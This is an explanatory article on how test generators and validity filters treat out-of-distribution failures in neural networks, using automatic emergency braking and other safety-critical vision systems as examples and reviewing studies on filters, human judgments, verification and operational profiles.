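# Whether out-of-distribution failures found by neural network testing matter for safety

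## What counts as an out-of-distribution failure

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers use neural networks to find pedestrians in a car's camera images, and are developing others to guide aircraft during landing. Because these networks have no written rules to check line by line, software engineers use test generators, which are programs that create or alter inputs to find ones that make the network give a wrong output. The generators find many such inputs, and many of them look unlike anything in the data the network learned from. These are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and researchers disagree about how useful the failures they cause are as evidence about safety.

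For example, an automatic emergency brake may use radar to detect an object ahead and a neural network to look for a pedestrian in the camera picture. The car brakes if it finds one on a collision course. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a brake of this kind, built in a driving simulator, and presents the whole argument for its safety. Suppose a team with a similar brake runs a test generator. The generator starts from a picture of a man crossing a country road, which the network handles correctly, and alters his clothes step by step until pale reflective bands run along his arms and legs. The network then no longer finds a pedestrian. Everyone on the team can see the man, though no picture in the training data looks like this one.

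The team can fix the failure by adding similar pictures to the training data and retraining. It can log the failure as a known weakness and later weigh it against the chance of meeting such a man. Or it can delete the picture if it believes the generator has produced something no camera will ever record.

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2025) reports night-time track tests of three 2023 car models at 25 miles per hour, with an adult-sized dummy crossing in front. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all, with or without added lighting. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in only one run of the whole study. IIHS does not know why the Honda and Mazda systems struggled, so the result doesn't prove that their training data lacked such clothing.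 But the strips followed a pattern similar to the one on the outfits road workers wear every day, so it would probably be a mistake to discard such cases as out-of-distribution.

### Learning from examples, and testing with altered ones

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. To train the network, developers feed in an example, compare the output with the right answer, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat this over all the training data. SMIRK's developers trained its pedestrian detector on simulated pictures of three adults: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress.

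The aim is a network that also does well on pictures it has not met. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, write this aim as a condition. Let S be the behaviour that the developers want, N the network, V the set of inputs that follow the same distribution as the training data, and ε an error rate that the developers will tolerate. Training has succeeded when

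Pr(N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε,

which means that on inputs from V the network gives the wanted output with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The condition covers nothing outside V. A network may well be right out there too, but its training supplies no reason to count on it.

A test generator usually starts from a seed, an input whose correct label the testers already know. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five generators that differ in what they alter. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, for instance by brightening the picture or adding noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change values inside a separate network that generates images, so the result can differ greatly from its seed and still look like a photograph. DeepJanus turns a handwritten digit into curves, shifts the points that control them and redraws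 the digit. A typical generator measures how close the tested network is to a wrong answer and alters the input to bring it closer, so the number of failures it generates doesn't estimate how often the network would fail in use.

A failure is a wrong output on a test input, judged against the output expected for that input. Nobody has labelled a newly generated picture, so generators assume that a small alteration to the original picture, called the seed, leaves its label unchanged. If the seed showed a 5, the altered picture should still count as a 5. This assumption is often wrong. Riccio and Tonella had 220 people label generated pictures. For photographs of house numbers, only 38% of the pictures that people could read, on average across the generators, still showed the seed's digit. People read one of the others, which had started as a 5, as a 1. A network that answered "1" to that picture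 would be right, but the generator would count a failure. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) still uses this convention, counting a failure whenever the network's prediction differs from its prediction on the seed.

An object detector can fail in more ways than a classifier because it has to find objects as well as name them. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) describes driving scenes that an image-generating model produced from text and a seed image of a car. In some scenes, a detector missed the car, mislabeled it, or reported objects that were not there. These failures occurred on 6.58% of the images, and those images resembled the seed at least as closely as the harmless ones did. But the comparison covered only 76 images, so 6.58% is five, which is hardly enough to establish that failing scenes are as realistic as the others. Some of the generated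 scenes also contained uneven road markings or unnatural text.

Borg and colleagues distinguish an emergency brake's failure to detect a pedestrian from ghost braking, an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. They rate the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but an attentive driver can still brake in that case, whereas the driver can do almost nothing about a sudden needless stop.

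### Four sets that the word "distribution" blurs

Safety engineers call the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain, or ODD. The boundary of an ODD is different from the one suggested by "out-of-distribution", which separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) repeats the standard definition of an ODD, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the features of traffic and road. Borg and colleagues chose a deliberately small ODD for SMIRK: single-lane asphalt roads in open country, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Nobody could list every situation in even this small domain, let alone in ordinary driving.

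*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws the boundaries as nested regions. The outermost, W, holds everything the world could present to the system. C, the ODD, is inside W, and M, the part of the ODD that the network's learned model covers, is inside C. M is smaller than C because the developers never collect enough data to cover the whole ODD. M also has holes, labelled B in the diagram, where the data were available but the network learned incorrectly.

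Their example is a traffic-sign reader in a self-driving car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside C, since nobody designed the car for Chinese roads. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training pictures may lie inside C but outside M, because the car is supposed to read it and the network has not learned it. A third sign may fall into a hole in M because the developers picked the training settings with the best overall score, and the network happened not to learn that sign under those settings. Hodge and colleagues count the holes as OOD with respect to the model. If OOD has its usual meaning of unlike the training data, a failure on the third sign is an ordinary training defect, not an OOD failure, when the training data held plenty of pictures of that sign.

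The rare sign is the important case because it shows that an OOD input can be one the system was meant to handle. SMIRK is a clearer example. Its specification lists children and male road workers among the pedestrians of the ODD, but Borg and colleagues held back the pictures of the child and the construction worker for final verification, so a child on that country road is inside the ODD but absent from the training data. The same gap appears in aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), whose application is aircraft landing, distinguishes inputs that are OOD but still inside the ODD, and warns that patchy training data may make a network more fragile on them. It also acknowledges that a network can be right outside its ODD, but sets those cases aside because such inputs should not reach the network.

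Specialists use these terms differently. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also distinguishes "in-ODD" from "in-distribution", but defines "in-distribution" in terms of the function the developers intended. SMIRK's child might count as in-distribution under that definition and as OOD under almost any other.

The edge of M is not sharp either. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) found that performance falls gradually as inputs move away from the training distribution, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of people. This contradicts the common belief that networks work well within their bounds and break as soon as an input crosses them. Any cutoff between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs therefore has to be chosen.

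The fourth set, which is not in the region diagram, contains the inputs that a person can recognise. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's own set of labels. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look absurd and still be plainly an animal. It need not resemble the training data either. Some generated digits in their study had backgrounds that were not quite black, whereas those in the original collection always are. People read these digits easily, but automated validity filters, which remove supposedly invalid inputs before anyone counts the failures, rejected many of them. Dola and colleagues use "valid" to mean belonging to V, the training distribution. Much of the dispute over generated failures comes from these different uses of the word.

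For a brake like SMIRK the sets cross as follows.

| Camera picture | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Can a person recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in casual clothes, clear day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child, clear day | Yes | No | Yes |
| Man lying on the road, clear day | Doubtful: the requirements cover upright pedestrians only | No | Yes |
| Man walking in heavy snowfall | No | No | Usually |
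| Random coloured noise | No | No | No |

A test that asks only whether a picture resembles the training data puts the child and the coloured noise in the same bin.

### The missing input check

Ordinary software can reject inputs it was not built for, as when a square root function reports an error for a negative number. In the general pattern Dola and colleagues describe, the code first checks whether the input is valid, then either runs its main logic or returns an error value. Testers can examine the check and the logic separately. A neural network has no separate check and no error value among its possible outputs, so the same layers of neurons turn any picture into one of the usual answers. In one small digit-reading network, 100 generated inputs that Dola and colleagues classed as valid activated almost the same number of neurons as 100 they classed as invalid, with a difference of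 one in 52. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a network that sorts pictures of animals, which will name an animal even when shown a car.

The animal classifier has no correct answer for a picture of a car, because none of its labels fits, so there is no expected output against which to judge a "failure". The pedestrian detector can correctly answer "no pedestrian" when shown a traffic cone, an empty road or a screen of noise. Borg and colleagues accordingly tested SMIRK with spheres, cubes and cones that crossed the road, and required that none of them trigger the brakes. An input that would be meaningless to a classifier can therefore still expose a ghost-braking hazard, provided that it could reach the detector in real use, perhaps because of a dirty lens or a broken sensor.

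Developers can add the missing check with a runtime monitor, a separate component that decides for each input whether to trust the network. SMIRK has one. Whether the monitor helps depends on which unfamiliar inputs it rejects and what the car does when it rejects one.

These failures eventually have to enter a safety case, a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case's claims hold only within the ODD, so a failure on the Chinese sign doesn't weaken the argument for the European car, but a failure on the rare European sign might. How much it would weaken the argument depends on what the case claims. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so one missed man in reflective bands is within the limit. If the detector misses every such man, it may still meet the limit on average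 over all pedestrians, but road workers would bear most of the risk.

Dola and colleagues hold that generated inputs from outside the training distribution add to the work of testing and reveal little more about the network's function, so generators should stop producing them. Lohn holds that a system in use is likely to meet situations outside the distribution its designers had in mind, so its performance there needs separate testing. Under Dola and colleagues' policy, the man in reflective bands would be left out of the test set if a model of the training data gave him a low enough probability, whereas testers following Lohn would look for inputs like him. The choice between these policies depends on what a failure on an unfamiliar input shows about the safety of the whole system. That depends on whether the input could occur at all, how often it would occur within the ODD, and whether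 the car would act on the network's mistake.

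## How a validity filter decides which failures to discard

Test generators produce failures faster than people can review them. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, collected 24,646 failing pictures for one image classifier under a single test setting. Testers therefore rely on validity filters. The common ones measure how closely a picture resembles the network's training data, which is how Dola and colleagues define "valid". Testers mostly want to know whether a person could label the picture, and many of the filters' mistakes come from treating resemblance to the training data and being labelable by a person as the same property.

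### Scoring a picture by rebuilding it

The best-known filters use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that developers train together on the same pictures as the network under test. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, each drawn at random from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the encoder outputs. The decoder turns the list back into a picture. During training, the developers adjust the weights of both networks to bring each rebuilt picture close to the original while keeping the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal one.

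The list is much shorter than the picture, so the VAE has to rely on regularities in its training data instead of copying every pixel. A VAE trained on handwritten digits should rebuild a new digit well and a shoe badly, so the filter uses the quality of the rebuilt picture to estimate how closely the original resembles the training data.

SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019) describe in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, scores a picture x by its average squared difference from the rebuilt picture x′:

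d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

The sum runs over every pixel and colour channel of a picture with width W, height H and C channels. A high score means the picture is unfamiliar. SelfOracle began as a runtime monitor for self-driving cars, and test researchers later used it as a filter.

Dola and colleagues built the other common filter, DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation). Its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel. The score is the probability of the original picture under those values, so pictures similar to the training data score high. A pixel that differs from its mean lowers the score less when its spread is large.

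### Two rules for the threshold

To set DAIV's threshold, the tester picks a second collection of pictures to serve as anomalies. They must have the same dimensions as the training pictures and show different things. For MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues chose FashionMNIST, which shows clothing. For SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, they chose CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, cars and ships. They scored the test pictures of both collections, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

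F = 2PR / (P + R)

The threshold chosen to separate digits from clothing wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and let through 1.42% of the clothing. For house numbers, the corresponding figures were 2.4% and 6.19%.

SelfOracle needs no anomalies. Stocco and Calzana record the reconstruction errors on the training pictures and fit a Gamma distribution to them, a lopsided curve for quantities that are always positive. The tester then chooses r, the share of normal pictures that the filter may wrongly reject, and the threshold is

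θ = G⁻¹(1 − r),

where G is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve. For one set of driving pictures the curve had shape 15 and rate 392, which puts the average error at about 0.038. With r at 1%, θ comes to about 0.065, or 1.7 times the average. With r at 0.01% it rises to about 0.086, and the filter lets more through. In simulated driving under normal conditions, the VAE version flagged 4.2% of the time windows when r was 5% and 0.3% when r was 1%, so the fitted curve erred on the lenient side.

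Neither rule uses human judgments or generated pictures. Generated failures are mostly altered digits, which are neither ordinary digits nor shoes, so a threshold that separates digits from shoes may fall anywhere among them. Riccio and Tonella ran both filters on house numbers that DeepXplore had altered. The two VAEs had similar architectures and the same training data, yet SelfOracle accepted 99% of the pictures and DAIV only 51%, because DAIV placed about half of them nearer to the CIFAR-10 anomalies. SelfOracle accepted so many because Riccio and Tonella had set r at 0.01%. Stocco and Calzana had found that below 1% their detector flagged hardly anything, even when a crash was approaching.

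The F-measure rule also needs anomalies that the VAE rebuilds badly, which can be hard to find. Dola and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can rate pictures of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures, and they chose MNIST and SVHN because the problem does not arise there. Riccio and Tonella had a similar problem with ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They followed Dola and colleagues' advice and used celebrity faces as the anomalies, but the VAE rebuilt many of the faces about as well as the ImageNet photographs, so no threshold separated the two. Both filters then accepted every generated ImageNet picture, including six that people had rejected as showing no real object. Road scenes are closer in variety to ImageNet than to handwritten digits, so this weakness matters for driver assistance.

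### How much the filters discard

Dola and colleagues found that on average 42% of generated tests were invalid. They ran three generators against eight networks, four for each kind of digit, and the average depends heavily on that choice. The filter rejected every test from DeepConcolic, a generator that searches for inputs to activate chosen neurons. It rejected over 90% of the handwritten digits that DeepXplore had altered by covering a patch, but under 1% of those DeepXplore had altered by scattering small squares. The rate also varied by network. Between 36% and 46% of the digits DLFuzz produced were invalid for three of the networks, and under 1% were invalid for the fourth.

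The type of detector also affected how many tests were rejected. Dola and colleagues repeated the count with PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the probability of a picture pixel by pixel. It matched the VAE's F-measure of 0.99 at separating digits from clothing. But it rejected every handwritten digit from DLFuzz and over 60% of DLFuzz's house numbers, compared with between 9% and 20% of the house numbers for the VAE.

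Berend filtered failing pictures with Outlier Exposure, a detector trained partly on examples of outliers, and rejected any picture that scored beyond the 99th percentile of the training data. The pictures came from coverage-guided generators, which favour alterations that exercise more of the network's behaviour. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this type of testing. When the tests measured coverage by counting how many neurons had been active, the filter removed 55.44% of the failures for CIFAR-10 but only 12.77% for MNIST. With a finer measure, which divides each neuron's range of outputs into bands and counts the bands reached, it removed 9.76% for CIFAR-10 and 7.72% for MNIST, so most of the gap between the two datasets disappeared.

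Berend also counted the pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Under the coarser measure, the filter removed 61.81% of these for CIFAR-10 and 79.18% for MNIST, larger shares than it removed from the failures. Evidently the network could correctly label many of the pictures that the filter classed as out-of-distribution. These percentages are rough, because the before and after counts probably come from separate runs. In one setting, the number of correctly labelled pictures rose slightly after filtering, which is impossible if the filter only deletes pictures from a fixed batch.

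Riccio and Tonella found that 84% of generated inputs were valid, so the filters discarded only 16%. These figures are averages over two filters and three datasets, including ImageNet, where the filters discarded nothing. Without ImageNet, the valid share falls to about 76%. The sample was also narrow, since each generator supplied only 100 images per dataset, or 20 for ImageNet, and every seed was an image of a "5" or a pizza.

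Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, added two filters that measure distance using the features a neural network extracts from a picture. DeepKNN measures how far a picture lies from its near neighbours in the training data, and DeepSVDD measures how far it lies from the centre of a sphere fitted around that data. All three studies included DLFuzz's altered handwritten digits, and the table gives the share that each judge called invalid. The networks and seeds differed between studies, so small differences in these shares mean little.

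| Judge | Dola and colleagues | Riccio and Tonella | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | Under 1% to 46%, depending on the network | 63% | 74% |
| SelfOracle | – | 15% | – |
| PixelCNN++ | 100% | – | 100% |
| DeepSVDD | – | – | 9% |
| DeepKNN | – | – | 15% |
| People | – | 0% | 8% |

The share discarded therefore cannot stand for the share of a generator's failures that are worthless.

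### Pictures that people accept and filters reject

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing site. Two assessors looked at each picture and either picked a label or said that none applied. The researchers dropped the pictures on which the two disagreed, which removed few handwritten digits but roughly a quarter of the house numbers, so human judgement is an uncertain standard for blurry photographs. On the remaining pictures, the filters agreed with the assessors 78% of the time.

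This is less impressive than it sounds, because the assessors judged most of the pictures valid. They accepted 96% of the handwritten digits, 81% of the house numbers and about 88% of the ImageNet pictures. A filter that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, ten points more than the real filters did.

The filters did even worse on handwritten digits. The assessors judged 19 of the pictures unreadable, and both filters accepted all 19. DAIV rejected 138 digits that both assessors could read, and SelfOracle rejected at least 60. Every handwritten digit that either filter discarded was a valid input. Of the 19 unreadable pictures, 18 came from DeepXplore, whose lighting change had turned some digits almost entirely white or black. A nearly blank picture is presumably easy for a VAE to reconstruct, while a legible digit on a slightly grey background is hard for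 one trained only on black backgrounds. Moving the threshold would not have helped, because any threshold that accepted the legible digits would also have accepted the nearly blank pictures.

The amount of evidence testers lose this way depends on how many of the rejected pictures still showed the seed's digit and so were true failures. Most of the handwritten digits that DAIV wrongly rejected came from DeepXplore and DLFuzz. People still read a "5" in 92% of DeepXplore's valid digits and 99% of DLFuzz's, so nearly all of those rejections discarded real mistakes by the network. Both filters also rejected 46 of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers that people could read. But only 9% of DeepJanus's valid house numbers still showed the seed's digit, so the filters lost perhaps four true failures.

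In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few volunteers judged each picture, and a third person settled disagreements. The DAIV filter rejected 94 of the 96 partly covered handwritten digits that people could read, while DeepKNN rejected 16. The researchers also altered frames from a car's front camera and asked whether each frame could plausibly come from real driving and whether a person could steer by it. People accepted all 100 frames with DLFuzz's faint noise, but PixelCNN++ rejected all 100 and DAIV rejected 37. Sinvad blurred its frames so badly that people rejected every one, yet DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted them all. On average, the filters agreed with people 49% to 77% of the time, depending on the filter and the kind of picture. Accepting everything would have scored 84% on the digits and 75% on the driving frames, so only DeepSVDD, at 77% on the driving frames, did better than no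 filter.

The wrongly rejected pictures therefore mostly had faint noise, an unusual background, a covered patch or missing colour. Cameras produce roughly the same four effects when they age, get dirty, are partly blocked or switch to night mode. Failures on such pictures are a plausible safety concern, and a filter may discard them while keeping failures on pictures too blurred for anyone to use.

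The filter can also discard failures caused by changes in weather and light. SelfOracle averages its error over the whole frame, so a change across the frame raises the score far more than a change to one small object. Suppose the reflective bands on the man crossing the country road fill 0.5% of the picture, and the VAE rebuilds them with ten times the error of an average pixel. With the Gamma curve above, the average error rises from 0.038 to 0.040, well below the threshold of 0.065, and the filter keeps the picture. Rain alters nearly every pixel. In a simulated drive by Stocco and Calzana, the error rose moderately in light rain and crossed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road. A runtime monitor should raise an alarm at that point, but a validity filter with the same score and threshold would delete the crash from the test results.

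Dola and colleagues went further and built the filter into the generator. Their version of DeepXplore searches for images that make the network fail and also score high on the VAE, and it keeps only those above the threshold. It found 5.6 times as many valid failures as the original for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, where "valid" again means that the VAE accepted them. However, this method leaves no rejected failures for testers to sample. If the VAE wrongly rejects digits on grey backgrounds, the generator steers away from them and the testers never learn that the network fails on them.

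### Filters since 2025

Researchers still use SelfOracle as a filter. *XMutant* (2025), which presents a newer test generator, combines SelfOracle with human assessors and justifies the choice by the filter's high agreement with people in a large comparative study, apparently Riccio and Tonella's. As the count above shows, that agreement is weak support. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports a check by two assessors instead. They accepted 11 of 25 failing MNIST pictures (44%) when the generator ran without restriction, and 80% at the best setting of a control that keeps it closer to typical pictures. The samples are small, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap suggests that testers can avoid many invalid inputs by adjusting the generator before they apply any filter.

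Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) offer the strongest recent evaluation in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, and they believe it is the first documented use of such a filter in industry. Their partner company, which inspects power lines with neural networks, started with 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles in South Korea. To prepare for Canadian weather, it used an image-editing model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths. Two trained labellers and then the company's experts checked the results. Only 54.2% of the pictures were valid, so accepting every picture would have been wrong almost half the time. Some of the invalid pictures were badly distorted, and in others the editing had hidden a defect or added a false one.

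Ghobari and colleagues set every threshold from human labels instead of from anomalies or a chosen rate. Their own filter combines 13 measures of the difference between a picture and its original, and sends uncertain cases to a person. It reached 97% accuracy on average and kept 99.5% of the valid pictures. A simpler version without human review was on average 15% more accurate than a VAE filter and kept at least 96% of the valid pictures. The VAE filter kept even more of them in nearly every comparison, but was less accurate because it let too many invalid pictures through. So, at least on pictures like these, a VAE filter need not discard many valid tests if its threshold is set from human labels.

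This labelling takes a lot of work. To reach 96% accuracy, people had to label 19.5% of the power-line pictures and 48.8% of a second set based on CIFAR-10. For 99%, they had to label 43% and 82.1%. These accuracies include the pictures that people labelled. Ghobari and colleagues also warn that a threshold found on one collection may not suit another, so a team using a new camera or working in a new country may have to label pictures again.

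The labels record only whether an expert could use the picture. One rejected picture shows the equipment in a white-out, where even an expert could not have found a defect. White-outs also happen in real Canadian winters, so the inspection network will receive such pictures in service even if its testers did not count them.

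## The case that discarded failures are false alarms

Setting thresholds from human labels would correct many of the filters' mistakes, but several researchers argue that even a perfect filter should discard failures on inputs unlike the training data. They believe these failures are usually false alarms with no bearing on safety in use. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

### Inputs with no right answer

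Some inputs, like the car shown to the animal classifier, have no right output, so no answer to them can count as a failure. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) argue more broadly that nobody can define a network's right behaviour without first naming the context in which it will work. They base this on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible contexts. They add that developers accept a small share of wrong outputs on purpose, since a network that fits every training example tends to do worse on new ones, so a single failing input proves little.

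The theorem covers every conceivable context, but a car's braking system operates in only one. Within that context, many inputs that are missing from the training data still have a right answer, such as "pedestrian" for the child on SMIRK's country road. Li and colleagues themselves take the context of use as their standard. In their example, a hospital adopts a foreign supplier's network for reading MRI scans and has to check it on its own patients and scanners. A scan unlike anything in the supplier's data may be routine there. So this argument justifies discarding inputs that nobody could label, but not those that are merely unfamiliar to the network.

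There is a correct way to handle even coloured noise if the tester looks at the whole system instead of the network alone. Dola and colleagues end their paper by sketching a "defensive" network, in which a detector checks each input first and returns an error if the input lies outside the training distribution. They would test the network only on inputs from inside that distribution, and the detector on a broader range. A detector that let the noise through would fail its test. They left building and testing this design to future work, but it gives the rejected pictures a second use, and a team that deleted them would have to generate them again to test the detector.

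### Review time and inflated coverage

Someone has to look at each failure and decide whether it reveals a defect. Dola and colleagues warn that developers who have to review many unreadable pictures may stop using test generators. Generating the pictures also takes machine time. For LeNet-1, the smallest of their digit-reading networks, DeepXplore ran on 200 seeds for about 104 minutes and produced one failure that their VAE accepted. With the VAE built into the search, it produced 29 in 97 minutes.

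The time needed to review failures is a good reason to give the rejected ones less attention, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. At ten seconds a picture, one person would need about 68 hours to review the 24,646 failures that Berend collected in a single setting. The team can instead review a random sample of what the filter rejects. If 1% of the rejected pictures were true failures, a sample of 300 would contain none of them with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if a reviewer finds no true failure among 300 pictures, which takes 50 minutes, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected pictures are true failures. If the reviewer does find some, the team can estimate how many true failures the filter is discarding.

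The complaint about coverage is that testers who aim to raise it have a reason to add invalid tests, which Dola and colleagues consider worthless. In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of the program that the tests have run, and testers use it to judge whether they have tested enough. For neural networks, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons, and the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of them, a coverage of 0.692. The first 100 invalid tests activated 35, and the two sets together activated 42, which raised the coverage to 0.808.

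The size of this effect depends on the generator. When DLFuzz supplied the tests for the same network, valid and invalid tests each reached 50%, and combining them added nothing. Over eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures, Dola and colleagues count invalid tests as matching or beating valid ones 72% of the time. But a third of those comparisons involve DeepConcolic, and the filter had rejected all of its tests, so valid tests scored zero. Without DeepConcolic, the share in their tables falls to about 59%.

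This evidence weakens the case for coverage as a measure, but it doesn't show that the failures are false alarms. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that coverage correlates only weakly with defects, so raising it may not uncover more of them. Some coverage measures are designed to rise when tests include unfamiliar inputs. Neuron boundary coverage, one of the four that Dola and colleagues used, counts neurons whose output falls outside the range seen on the training data. A team that still wants a coverage score can compute it from the valid tests alone and list failures from invalid tests separately.

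### Retraining on unfamiliar failures

Berend reports the most striking number in favour of discarding. The experiment altered training pictures with eight common operations, such as geometric distortions and colour changes, and collected the pictures on which the network then failed. Berend retrained the network on the original training set plus 10,000 of these failures, which were either picked at random, all in-distribution according to the filter, or all out-of-distribution. Adding in-distribution failures gave 10.05% higher accuracy than adding random ones. Adding only out-of-distribution failures lowered accuracy by 54.62% on average.

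The test set held 2,000 other failures, which all the testing frameworks had found and the retraining had not used. It held no ordinary pictures, so the result does not show that the network became worse at its normal job. The original network had presumably got all 2,000 pictures wrong, so its accuracy on them would have been about zero and could not have fallen by 54.62%. The comparison must therefore be with another retrained version, probably the one that used random failures. On that reading, retraining on the out-of-distribution failures was a poor way to repair the network, but it did not make the network worse on the test pictures.

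Wrong labels may also explain part of the gap, since an altered picture keeps its seed's label even when it no longer shows the same thing. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, so 10,000 additions make up a seventh of the new training set. If many of them were mislabeled, accuracy would suffer even if unfamiliar pictures did no harm in themselves. Berend does not report how many of the labels were still correct.

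Whether a failure is a hazard doesn't depend on whether it makes a good training example. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people wearing reflective bands, and adding thousands of pictures of them to its training set makes it worse at finding everyone else. The team would need another repair, such as a more varied set of pictures or a runtime monitor, because a car using the original detector would still not stop for a person in the bands. To learn about safety from a retraining experiment, the team would have to measure accuracy before and after on ordinary pictures and on correctly labelled unusual ones from the system's own domain.

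### Noise as a counterexample

Testing checks a finite number of inputs, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. One common method, deductive verification, turns each neuron into an equation, adds the condition that the network violates the property, and gives them all to a constraint solver. If the solver shows that no input satisfies them all, the property is proved. Otherwise it usually returns a counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

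In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) checked whether small networks that read handwritten digits have confidence above a chosen value whenever they read a picture as a given digit. When the range of inputs was not limited, the counterexamples were often random noise, and the researchers could not find one that looked close to the original digits. This is unsurprising, since the pictures had 196 pixels and almost every combination of 196 grey values looks like noise.

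They then added an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds a picture much as the VAE filters do. The new property applied only to pictures that the autoencoder could rebuild with an error of at most ε:

d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε ⇒ the property holds for x,

where g(x) is the rebuilt picture and d measures the largest difference at any pixel. The counterexamples that they show for this version look like digits. These are selected illustrations without a count, so the experiment demonstrates what the method can do but not how often it works.

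Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, replace the autoencoder with a flow model, a reversible network trained to turn a simple random distribution into the distribution of the data. Because it is reversible, it gives a probability density p(x) for every picture x. The tester can then limit the search to the set

{x : p(x) > t},

with t chosen so that the set holds, for example, the most typical 1% of the distribution. An autoencoder offers no such control over probability. On digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, the solver returned noise when it could search everywhere, and recognisable sevens and eights when it searched only the typical 1%.

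In both studies, the noise was a valid counterexample to a badly specified property. The property required high confidence on anything the network reads as a 7, including noise, although testers should want low confidence on noise. Restricting the inputs fixes this, and so does rewriting the property. Abu Zaid and colleagues rewrite it in a further experiment, requiring low confidence on inputs meant to cover the tail of the distribution, where pictures are atypical and training data are scarce. The solver then found odd-looking zeros and nines that the classifier had labelled with high confidence. The researchers consider these useful because they show that the network's confidence is badly calibrated, but a filter that kept only typical digits would have removed them.

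Limiting the range also limits what a proof covers. Xie and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that developers do not typically expect a network to process out-of-distribution data, but developers of a road camera have to expect it. If the autoencoder rebuilds the man in reflective bands with an error above ε, the property does not cover him, and the solver could prove it for every picture in the range while the detector still misses him.

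### How often the input occurs

The argument from probability of use is harder to answer, because it applies even to clear pictures with an obvious label. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites an older finding that in some traditional software systems, about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. A team can spend its budget fixing many such bugs and leave the product hardly more reliable. Most test generators are designed to find as many failures as possible, so teams that use them risk the same mistake.

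Zhao and colleagues base their alternative on the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in actual use. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network handles correctly but receives a different output. They call it operational if the system has a relatively high chance of encountering it. This condition is stricter than realism, because a photograph of a pedestrian on stilts could be realistic even though few cars will ever encounter one.

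In the proposed method, the team first estimates the operational profile and builds a dataset from it. It then picks seeds that are both common in use and likely to lie near a failure, and searches around each one for failing inputs that still look natural. Naturalness stands in for probability because nobody can estimate the probability of every picture. The team then retrains the network on the inputs it finds, estimates the new network's reliability, and repeats the process until the reliability is good enough. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no experiments.

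Bensalem and colleagues give the formula behind this reasoning. Let Op(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The failure probability is

P(failure) = Σ Op(x) · F(x),

summed over all possible inputs. They equate it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. The sum can also run over regions, or kinds of input, in which case each region contributes its probability of use multiplied by its own failure rate.

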